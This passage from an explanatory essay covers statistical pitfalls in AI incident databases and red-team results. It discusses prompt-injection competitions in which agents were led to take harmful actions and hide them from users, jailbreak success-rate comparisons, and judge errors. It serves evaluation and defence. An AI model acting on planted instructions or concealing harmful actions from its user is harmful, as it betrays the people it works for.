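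Researchers can use crash data alone to partly check the assumption that blameless drivers are a random sample of traffic. *Statistical methods to support induced exposure analyses of traffic accident data* tests whether the at-fault driver's group predicts the blameless driver's group, which it shouldn't if the assumption holds. *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina* compares blameless drivers in 90,467 two-vehicle crashes with those in 9,295 three-vehicle crashes, on the theory that the three-vehicle group is closer to a random sample.

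Jang applied the method to rear-end crashes involving driverless cars. The driverless cars hit the car in front 0.121 times for every time they were hit from behind (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. The result assumes that cars get hit in proportion to how much they drive. If driverless cars brake abruptly and get hit twice as often as a result, the corrected ratio would be about 0.24, still far below 1.

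Jang found no sign of this problem, because driverless cars were stationary at impact in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is only weak reassurance, because a car hit while braking is still moving, so abrupt braking could produce this pattern.

The method also depends on how the striking car is identified. Jang had a language model read the crash descriptions, which the operators write. The driverless car was the striker in 26 crashes according to the contact points on the cars, but the model classified it as the striker in only 7 of those. Jang therefore used the contact points for the main estimate.

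The same idea could work for AI agents that share a workspace. Suppose a developer has records of incidents in which one agent overwrote another's work, and agents running a new model did the overwriting in 40% of incidents but lost work in 20%. The odds ratio is (0.4/0.6)/(0.2/0.8) ≈ 2.7, so the new model is estimated to overwrite other agents' work about 2.7 times as often as the other models do for the same amount of activity. If the new model saves its files more often or locks them while editing, its agents will lose less work than their activity would suggest, and the estimate will be too high.

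## What incident databases record and miss

A file of failures needs a good comparison group, but it must also include failures with the risk factor at the same rate as failures without it. A developer that has searched its own logs thoroughly may have such a file. A public incident database almost certainly doesn't meet this requirement, because an event usually has to make the news to be included.

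### How an event gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harmful event and a database entry:

1. Detection: the harm happens, and someone could notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it, often a journalist.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
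6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates passes all six steps easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to pursue a case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

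Biases at each step multiply. If one kind of failure is 1.2 times as likely as another to pass each of the six steps, it is about three times as likely to end up in the database (1.2⁶ ≈ 3).

The two main databases differ mostly in the last two steps. The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in articles, which its editors then review. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles about incidents that they happen to read. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024, and that the most common news source was the *Guardian*.

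So few people contribute reports that one person's interests can change the totals. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They warn that this cluster may result from sampling bias, because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. According to the OECD, a news service first groups articles into events and tags those that involve AI. A small language model discards the events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. The software then compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a language model determines whether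 to merge it with any of them.

The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, so it is likely to record later articles as a separate event. A lawsuit filed months after a death can therefore look like a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. Editors of the AI Incident Database, by contrast, may file several related events as one incident.

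By mid-2026 the OECD's monitor contained 9,218 incidents and the AI Incident Database 1,460, but this doesn't mean the OECD had found six times as many failures.

### How unequal reporting distorts an odds ratio

The expected number of records depends on three things:

recorded count = exposure × risk × reporting probability

Suppose that a public database covers the invented deployment, and that leaks with web access on are three times as likely to get in, perhaps because they make better stories:

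| | Web access on | Web access off |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Risk of a leak | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Leaks | 1,000 | 800 |
| Reporting probability | 30% | 10% |
| Recorded leaks | 300 | 80 |

The odds that web access was on are 300/80 = 3.75 among the recorded leaks and about 0.25 among sessions without a leak. The odds ratio is therefore 15, although the true figure is 5. With a sound comparison group, the earlier formula for uneven selection reduces to

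recorded odds ratio = true odds ratio × (r₁/r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the reporting probabilities for failures with and without the factor.

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If the database contained 3% of one kind of leak and 1% of the other, the odds ratio would still be 15. If it contained 1% of both, the odds ratio would be 5, even though 99% of leaks were missing. So a low reporting rate alone isn't a reason to dismiss an odds ratio.

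The formula also gives a sensitivity bound. Suppose the analyst doesn't know r₁/r₀ but is confident that neither kind of leak is more than G times as likely to be reported as the other. Then the true odds ratio is between the recorded one divided by G and the recorded one multiplied by G. If the recorded odds ratio is 15 and G = 3, the true one is between 5 and 45. To allow for sampling error as well, the analyst can divide the lower end of the confidence interval by G and multiply the upper end by G. With 300 and 80 recorded leaks and the earlier sample of 1,800 non-failures, the interval of 11.5 to 19.8 becomes 3.8 to 59.

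Differences in reporting could explain the whole observed odds ratio of 15 only if leaks with web access were 15 times as likely to be recorded as leaks without it. The analyst can sometimes rule this out, because a probability can't exceed 1. If at least 10% of leaks without web access are recorded, leaks with web access can be at most ten times as likely to be recorded, so the true odds ratio must be at least 15/10, or 1.5.

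Another check uses the share of all failures that the database contains. Web access was on in 79% of the recorded leaks and 20% of all sessions. Even if web access was off in every unrecorded leak, sessions with web access would still be overrepresented among leaks if the database contained more than 20/79, or about 25%, of all leaks. In this example it contains 21%, so the check is inconclusive. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend bounds of this general kind for incident data. The bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows.

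Srivastava and Sah also suggest the E-value, a common measure of how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a relative risk (RR). The formula is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), which gives about 29.5 for a relative risk of 15. A confounder would have to be linked that strongly to both web access and leaks. Unequal reporting could explain away the same relative risk with a ratio of only 15, so a high E-value is little evidence against reporting bias.

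### A test against California's collision reports

Analysts can rarely check reporting probabilities, because nobody has a full list of failures. Self-driving cars in California are a partial exception. Companies that test them on public roads must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, as well as how many miles the cars drive. Chen and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from the news.

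The monthly counts in the two series were only weakly correlated (0.12). Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to no more than 0.20, so slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the months in each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the month's count and the recent trend. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. An algorithm for detecting sudden shifts found five in the mandatory reports and three in the news-based series, but only two, in February 2021 and November 2024, appeared in both.

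This is good evidence that news-based counts are a poor guide to collisions in California, but weaker evidence about reporting probabilities, because the two series count different kinds of event. California's reports cover collisions of any severity, but only those in the state involving companies in its testing programme. The database's incidents come from several jurisdictions, include some involving Teslas with a human driver supervising, and need not involve a collision. One concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance features.

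The news-based series is also sparse, with no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. California had at least one collision in every month, so the phases could not have agreed in those 46. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, where about eight would be expected by chance.

Small counts also lower the correlation. If the database contained a constant 8% of California's collisions, and collisions averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, random variation would still limit the correlation to about 0.4. The observed correlation of 0.12, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.3, is lower, but not by much.

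Chen and colleagues say the comparison covers 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period has only 74 months. Eighty-five months would run to January 2026, almost a year after their incident series stops. If the analysis counted the extra months as having no incidents, it would have understated the agreement.

Chen and colleagues then divided the database's incidents by the miles driven in California. From December 2020 to November 2024 there were 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 per month, enough to roughly halve it over the four years. They take this as a sign that the number of incidents is due to growing deployment rather than growing risk. But the fall isn't statistically significant (p = 0.27), and the data are also compatible with a rise of similar size. The calculation also includes incidents from several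 places but only miles driven in California.

The most convincing part of the comparison concerns October 2023, when a robotaxi run by Cruise reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Incidents in the news-based series rose slightly over the following six months because the press covered the story so heavily. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but anyone using that series would have missed the fall in collisions.

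Chen and colleagues argue that a knowledgeable person can still learn a lot by reading the entries. They chose Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 and the 2023 accident as the main turning points. But they already knew how the industry had developed, so their choice doesn't show that a panel of experts could have spotted the turning points at the time.

### Why a company's count is not its risk

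Incident databases make it easy to count incidents by company. In Agarwal and Nene's tally from May 2024, Tesla had the most incidents with 39, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28, while Cruise had 12.

Cruise had far more database entries per car than Tesla. After the October 2023 accident, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, while Tesla had sold millions. At Cruise's rate, every million Teslas would have produced more than 12,000 database entries. This doesn't prove that Cruise's cars were more dangerous, either. A robotaxi probably drives more miles than a private car, and a crash without a human driver is more likely to make the news as an AI failure.

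The newest and largest tally has the same problem. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three databases into 9,001 incidents since 2016. To find out whether companies had warned investors about the relevant kind of risk, they focused on 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of these incidents. The researchers don't present this as a safety ranking, and they warn that media coverage overrepresents large, English-speaking companies.

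Amazon has 150 incidents in the study and Apple has 72, a ratio of 2.1. By the formula above, this equals the ratio of their exposures times the ratio of their risks times the ratio of their reporting probabilities. If people used Amazon's AI systems three times as much and reporting was equal, Amazon's risk per use would be about 0.7 times Apple's. If Apple's failures were also twice as likely to be reported, Amazon's risk would be 1.4 times Apple's. We don't know the exposure ratio or the reporting ratio, and it isn't clear what unit of use would suit both a warehouse robot and a phone assistant.

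The rules for including companies also affect which incidents are counted. OpenAI doesn't appear among the 1,901 incidents because it doesn't file with the SEC, although more incidents involve OpenAI than any company in the study except Alphabet. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, partly because many records of misuse don't name a company that provided or deployed the system.

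Researchers also have to decide who was responsible. For example, hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. The AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers of the system, but Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the incident only to Meta. A deepfake scam advertisement on Facebook can also count towards Meta's total, even if someone outside Meta made it with another company's software.

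In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, AI Incident Database editors Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) call matching by tool or vendor name the least reliable way to find past incidents relevant to a new system. A widely used model is linked to incidents from many different applications, most of which have nothing to do with what a particular customer plans to do with it.

Comparing companies is more reasonable when they do similar things, report under the same rules and publish their exposure. Two robotaxi companies testing in California come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but differences in where and when their cars drive could still explain a difference in collisions per mile.

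### Preventing a repeat

Defenders of incident databases can fairly say that they were meant mainly to help people avoid repeating failures, not to measure risk. The AI Incident Database took its inspiration from aviation, where investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents so that the industry can learn from them. An engineer who learns how a system failed can fix the same weakness elsewhere without knowing how often it causes failures.

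Kornilova and colleagues describe one way to do this. A language model reads each incident and writes a short statement of what the system was meant to do, as someone might have written it before the failure. Software then compares these statements with a company's own planned uses of AI. A company building a coding assistant could learn that an earlier assistant had reproduced unlicensed code, even if the two use different models. Their post gives no figures on whether such warnings have prevented failures, and they caution that finding no matching incident doesn't mean there is no risk.

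For this purpose, a mechanism needs to appear in the database only once. Suppose each failure it causes has a 1% chance of being recorded, independently of the others. The chance that the database contains at least one is about 95% after 300 failures, but under 10% after ten. So the argument works well for common failures, but poorly for rare ones and for harms like the biased credit-scoring model, whose chance of being reported may be close to zero.

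The entry must also explain what went wrong, and news reports often don't. Richards and colleagues cite a study that identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death in a self-driving crash, but that study could draw on official investigations, which don't exist for most AI incidents. The database's editors have tried to get more information by collecting responses from the companies involved. They had tagged 163 reports as responses by March 2025, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were official statements a company had made on its own initiative. Even those didn't say what the company had learned or would do differently.

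Richards and colleagues think the database is more useful for studying how people react to failures. For example, one entry covers fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey school, which led to parent meetings, a police investigation and calls for new laws, although nobody had identified a developer or deployer. The entry records the community's response in some detail, but it doesn't show how common such images are.

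### Trends and media attention

Mengesha and colleagues make a stronger claim for incident data, which is that trends can be more reliable than totals. Comparing two years gives

change in recorded count = change in exposure × change in risk × change in reporting probability

where each change is the second year's figure divided by the first year's. If the database misses the same share of failures in both years, the last term is 1. Suppose recorded leaks rise from 100 to 150 while use doubles. The risk per use has then fallen by a quarter, whether the database contains 2% of leaks or 80%.

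But if the share of leaks that the database records rises from 2% to 3% over the same period, the risk has halved, and if the share falls from 2% to 1%, the risk has risen by half. The argument therefore depends on reporting staying constant, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

News coverage is the most obvious one, as the Cruise example shows. Chen and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025, using Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of public attention. When searches were one standard deviation higher, the database had 1.88 times as many incidents, after adjusting for time and the availability of deepfake software. An effect that large would make an unchanged risk look almost twice as high. The estimate is very imprecise, though, with a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 4.2 (p = 0.12).

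People may search for deepfakes because deepfakes are causing more harm. Adjusting for searches would then remove part of the real increase in harm along with the reporting bias.

The database can add to the news coverage it depends on. In 2026 its blog stated that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, according to Chen and colleagues, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. Articles like that may well encourage people to look for more cases and submit them.

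Changes in exposure can be just as hard to measure. The database added 13.2 deepfake incidents a month between February and September 2025, more than in any earlier period Chen and colleagues identified. Yet their adjusted measure of risk was close to its long-run average, because they estimated that deepfake tools had become much more available. They based that estimate on how many GitHub users had starred eight open-source projects, a weak proxy for how many deepfakes people make. They leave open whether the risk had returned to normal.

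The databases' own methods change as well. The OECD replaced its older machine-learning classifier with language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier entries with the new method. Until it finishes, a jump in the incident count around that date could come from the change in method. The AI Incident Database's count could also shift if one prolific contributor joined or left.

Counts for recent months are particularly unreliable, because incidents often enter a database long after they happen. In the cases where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median gap between the start of the harm and the incident's date in the database was 117 days. Without a correction, this delay can make a steady risk seem to be falling. Chen and colleagues correct for it in their deepfake data by multiplying the latest month's count by as much as five, so their most recent figures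 depend heavily on the assumption that delays haven't changed.

A trend is easiest to trust for failures that nearly always get recorded. If a database contains 80% of deaths involving driverless cars, better coverage alone can raise the count by at most a quarter. If it contains 2% of data leaks, better coverage could multiply the count by up to fifty even if the actual number of leaks stayed the same.

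## What red-team results measure

Unlike an incident database, a red-team exercise can record failed attacks as well as successful ones. But people often confuse the full log of attempts with the set of successful attacks.

Testers choose their inputs before they see the outcomes, so a full log of their attempts resembles the earlier sample of 5,000 sessions with web access on and 5,000 with it off. The log gives success rates for those attempts and the relative risk between any two groups of them, but not how often people send such inputs in deployment. A collection of only the successful attempts has no comparison group, so it gives neither the success rates nor the frequency of the inputs in deployment.

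### Attempts, submissions and successes

Prompt injection means planting instructions in an email, web page or file so that an AI agent that reads them acts against its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried this on 13 models.

Participants could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is therefore 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The 3.2% figure counts all 203,954 unsubmitted attempts as failures, although participants may have missed some successes. The 12.8% figure excludes attempts that participants didn't think were worth submitting. The true success rate per attempt is probably between the two, and close to 3.2% if participants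 were good at spotting successes.

Dziemian and colleagues calculate success rates by dividing successful attacks by attempts. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relative risk of 17. The odds ratio is (0.085/0.915)/(0.005/0.995), or about 18.5.

Other counts from the same competition give very different ratios:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Ratio |
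|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 19,600 | about 12,000 | 1.6 |
| Successes per attempt | 8.5% | 0.5% | 17 |
| Successes | about 1,670 | about 60 | 28 |
| Attacks in the benchmark | 344 | 44 | 7.8 |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 | 2.8 |

Participants attacked Gemini 1.6 times as often, and each attack was 17 times as likely to succeed (the relative risk), so a sample of only the successful attacks would contain 28 times as many against Gemini.

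The benchmark contains 2,679 successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues kept for testing other models. They took at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, so a scenario in which a model failed nine times counts as much as one in which it failed 200 times. The cap keeps attacks on the weakest models from dominating the benchmark, but it also removes information about how often each model failed. The benchmark includes about a fifth of the successful attacks on Gemini and nearly three-quarters of those on Opus, so an analyst who combined it with the unsuccessful attempts from the full log would get an odds ratio of about 5 instead of 18.5.

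The results also depend on how success is defined. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini took the harmful action, hidden or not, about 16% of the time, while the most robust models did so 1% to 3% of the time. The relative risk of a harmful action is therefore between about 5 and 16.

The figure of 8,648 is also not the number of distinct weaknesses, because Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but not near-copies. One participant contributed 63 successful attacks that were minor variations on a single template. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports a case where near-copies may have made a larger collection less useful. Two automated tools attacked the same model on 560 tasks, and one found 7,132 successful attacks while the other found 4,282. Researchers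 then retrained the model separately on each collection and tried new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other version on 11. The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few attacks. The gap could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four experiments.

Near-copies also make the results look more precise than they are. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for scenarios where agents use tools. An interval that narrow requires about 90,000 independent attempts. But about 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity in the competition, and an attacker who finds something that works will usually try it again.

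### From the test to real use

Attackers in the competition could see the agent's conversation with the user and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know much less, and Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an "upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability rather than real-world attack frequencies". The results clearly don't measure real-world frequencies, but they are an upper bound only for attackers no more skilled or persistent than the participants.

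Even if the success rates were exactly right for real attacks, the developer would still need to know how common those attacks are. Suppose an assistant leaks data in 5% of attacked sessions and 0.01% of all others. If attackers target one session in 10,000, a million sessions include 5 leaks from attacks and about 100 from ordinary use. If they target one session in 100, a million sessions include 500 leaks from attacks and 99 from ordinary use. A red-team log would look the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell whether attacks or ordinary mistakes are the bigger problem. That requires data from real use, which is why Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested prompts selected for failures against production rates.

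The mix of attacks can also change which system looks safer. Take two systems and two kinds of attack:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of attacks by email | 10% | 2% |
| Success rate of attacks by web page | 1% | 4% |
| Overall, if half the attacks come by email | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Overall, if a tenth of the attacks come by email | 1.9% | 3.8% |

A red team that splits its effort equally across attack routes would rate System A as riskier. But if nine in ten real attacks come through web pages, System B fails twice as often as System A.

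Something similar happened in tests that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in September 2026. The security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition, used an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 tries at each. With reasoning turned on for both models, 9.26% of tries succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Claude Opus 5, a relative risk of 3.5. When Gray Swan used a stronger attacker on the same scenarios, the success rates rose to 56.87% for Fable 5.1 and 90.93% for Opus 5, a relative risk of 0.63, so Opus 5 now looked worse.

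Neither result shows which model is safer in use, because Gray Swan had trained both attackers on the test scenarios. The results also may not describe Fable 5.1 itself, because a safety filter passed most of its requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on a response from that model. The rates describe the product as Anthropic had set it up for the test, and they would change if Anthropic adjusted the filter.

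### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable if they accurately estimate quantities worth comparing. In practice, this requires the same attack goals, the same rule for counting a success, and judges that are equally accurate for both.

Attack goals are the supposedly harmful things that testers ask for. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a published set of 160 such prompts and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they thought there was only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. If many of the goals are harmless, a high attack success rate may only show that a system is helpful.

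Rules for counting successes can differ even within a single study. Huang and colleagues reported that their method for getting past a model's safeguards succeeded on 89% of prompts, compared with 31% for an older method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method was counted as succeeding if any of 392 responses to a prompt succeeded, while the older method had only one response per prompt. If each response has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

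*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that two jailbreak methods swapped rank when the number of responses allowed per goal changed. The first method got one response for each of 50 goals and succeeded on 32% of them, while the second got up to 25 responses per goal and succeeded on 64%. When both got up to five, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. The researchers had also changed how the second method searched for attacks, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

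*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts a goal as achieved only if every try succeeds. If each of three independent tries has a 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 87.5%, and the chance that all three succeed is 12.5%. The strict rule measures how reliably an attack works, while the looser rule, which requires only one success, suits a developer worried about an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

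### What repeated tries do to the ratios

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success per try against one system and a 5% chance against another. If the tries are independent and the chance stays the same, the probability of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance per try. That gives:

| Tries per goal | Safer system | Riskier system | Relative risk | Odds ratio | Risk difference (points) |
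|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 4.2 | 6.3 | 31 |
| 40 | 33.1% | 87.1% | 2.6 | 13.7 | 54 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% | 1.6 | 97 | 36 |

The relative risk falls from 5 to 1.6 while the odds ratio rises from 5.2 to about 97, even though neither system has changed. The relative risk falls, again, because risks cannot exceed 100%. The odds ratio rises because it also compares the shares of goals on which the attacker never succeeds, which are 36.6% and 0.6% after 100 tries.

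The number of tries an attacker needs gives a more stable comparison. For an even chance of success, an attacker needs about 69 tries against the safer system and 14 against the riskier one. The ratio between them, about 5, does not depend on how many tries the testers chose.

Where success rates stay low, the relative risk changes much less. On a newer version of Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic reports success rates of 0.1% in one try and 1.0% in 15 tries for Fable 5.1, and 0.4% and 4.8% for Opus 5. The relative risk for Opus 5 compared with Fable 5.1 is about 4 for one try and 4.8 for 15, and rounding in the reported rates could explain the difference.

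The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose instead that nine goals in ten are impossible against either system. Each try at the remaining tenth works 10% of the time against one system and 50% against the other. The average chances per try are again 1% and 5%. But after 100 tries, the attacker has succeeded on almost all the possible goals against both systems. Both success rates are about 10%, so the relative risk and the odds ratio are both about 1.

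In Anthropic's coding tests, a 2.68% chance of success per try would have produced at least one success in 99.6% of scenarios after 200 tries if every scenario had been equally hard. The weaker attacker actually succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios (67.5%) against Opus 5 and in 31 against Fable 5.1. The odds ratio between the two models was 3.7 per try but only 1.7 per scenario, so it fell with repeated tries instead of rising.

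In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the chance of success vary between goals. They found that one attack method did worse than another with a single try per goal but better by 15 tries. This reversal could not happen if all goals were equally hard.

Their model can also predict what more tries would do. For large numbers of tries, the share of goals on which the attacker has not yet succeeded changes as

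share after N tries = share after n tries × (n/N)^g

where g depends on how many goals have a chance close to zero. More such goals mean a smaller g and slower progress. Suppose an attacker has succeeded on 40% of goals after 100 tries and g is 0.4. After 1,000 tries the figure would be 76%, whereas the formula for equally hard goals predicts 99%. In their tests, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per goal to predict success rates at 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The result applies only to the goals, attack method, model and judge they used to estimate g, and forecasting behaviour too rare to show up in a test is harder.

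Tries may not be independent, either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that repeated near-copies, independent variations and attacks that adapt to earlier replies produce different curves. It recommends choosing the numbers of tries before the test and reporting the results for each, because a researcher who chooses afterwards can pick the most flattering one.

Many tries can also make an attack look effective when it adds little. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without any attack. None succeeded when asked once, but when each was asked 100 times, their strictest automated judge found at least one success for half of them. Chouldechova and colleagues reached a success rate of 83% on a different set of prompts by asking the same model 50 times with its randomness setting turned up. The best attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model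 with about as many tries. The five-point gap may not mean much because the two studies used different judges, but a new attack should have to beat plain repetition.

### How judges' errors change a success rate

Testers rarely read thousands of responses themselves, so another program usually decides which attacks succeeded. Write t for the true success rate. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that with one try per goal the expected measured rate is

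measured rate = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t)

They give an example of two equally safe systems that score 0.46 and 0.60. Attacks on each succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Those figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes counted (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Other responses wrongly counted (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
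| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge must therefore have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for both systems, not just the same overall accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

A judge with the same error rates for both systems can still badly distort the relative risk if successes are rare. Suppose the true success rates are 0.5% and 8.5%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The measured success rates are then 1.4% and 8.6%, so the relative risk falls from 17 to about 6. The systems are still ranked correctly, and the risk difference only falls from 8.0 to 7.1 percentage points.

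If the testers know the judge's error rates, they can reverse the formula:

t = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5, and for System B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5. To estimate the error rates, people have to check a sample of responses from each system, including some that the judge counted as failures. When successes are rare, the sample must be large, because an error of half a percentage point in the FPR could be as big as the true success rate.

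Judges can disagree widely about how often an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack on three small models. One judge counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and gave one kind of attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight. Another judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, gave the same kind of attack 2.7%, the lowest. When the researchers read 50 of the responses, they found that 31 just restated the request. The language model seems more trustworthy here, but nobody had checked its accuracy on these responses.

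Repeated tries make at least one false positive more likely. With a false positive rate of 1%, a perfectly safe system has a 63% chance of at least one false success in 100 independent tries. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 the same requests 100 times, the judge that looked for refusal phrases marked at least one success for every request. The language model judge did so for 50% of requests, and one of the researchers, who read the responses informally, estimated about 42%.

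### What red-teaming is good for

Red-teaming, like a verified incident record, can prove that a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use from most of their criticism because it doesn't involve comparing rates. An unusual attack that works once is more useful for this purpose than many repeats of a familiar one.

If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 0.1%, but only for attacks like those the testers used. Another attacker may succeed far more often, as Anthropic's second set of coding results shows.

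Red-teaming also allows controlled comparisons. A developer can run the same 1,000 attacks on an assistant with a new filter off and on, using the same number of tries and the same judge. If 80 succeed without the filter and 20 with it, the filter cuts the success rate by three-quarters for those attacks. Differences in the testers' skill or choice of goals can't explain the result, because both versions received the same attacks. The developer still has to check that the judge makes the same errors with the filter on, since a filter that changes the wording of responses might lead the judge to misclassify them.

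Fixed inputs should not be chosen by how well they worked against one of the systems being compared. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their benchmark of successful attacks, about 67 of them (2.5%) succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark included 44 attacks that had already beaten Opus, and at least half of those worked again. So at least about a third of Opus's failures came from attacks chosen because they had already worked against it. For this reason, Anthropic now reports results on Gray Swan's benchmark only for models that weren't in the competitions.

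The same problem can make a fix look more effective than it is. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 attacks that beat the old version of its assistant, and 450 of them beat the new version. The fix seems to have cut successful attacks by more than half. But an attack's success is partly luck, and if the developer ran the same attacks on the old version again, perhaps only 500 would work. The developer should therefore compare 450 with 500, which is a cut of 10%.

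## Measuring how often failures happen in use

To find the base rate, a developer has to measure failures in ordinary use, and it must first decide what to divide them by. Suppose the million sessions in the invented deployment came from 50,000 users and contained ten responses each, and the 1,800 leaks affected 1,500 different users:

| Unit | Number of units | Units with a leak | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
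| Response | 10,000,000 | 1,800 | 0.018% |
| Session | 1,000,000 | 1,800 | 0.18% |
| User | 50,000 | 1,500 | 3% |

All three rates describe the same leaks. The rate per user also depends on the length of the period, because more users will have had a leak after a year than after a week.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anyone who confused the two figures would be wrong by a factor of seven. Together, the figures can also be used to estimate how concentrated these messages are. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, the users with such signs would have sent an average of about five of these messages each.

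The choice of denominator can also reverse a comparison. Suppose assistant A fails in 2 of every 1,000 sessions and gives 20 responses per session, while assistant B fails in 1 of every 1,000 sessions and gives 5 responses per session. A is twice as risky per session but half as risky per response. The rate per session is the fairer comparison if A needs 20 responses to finish a job that B finishes in 5, but the rate per response is fairer if A's users ask for more.

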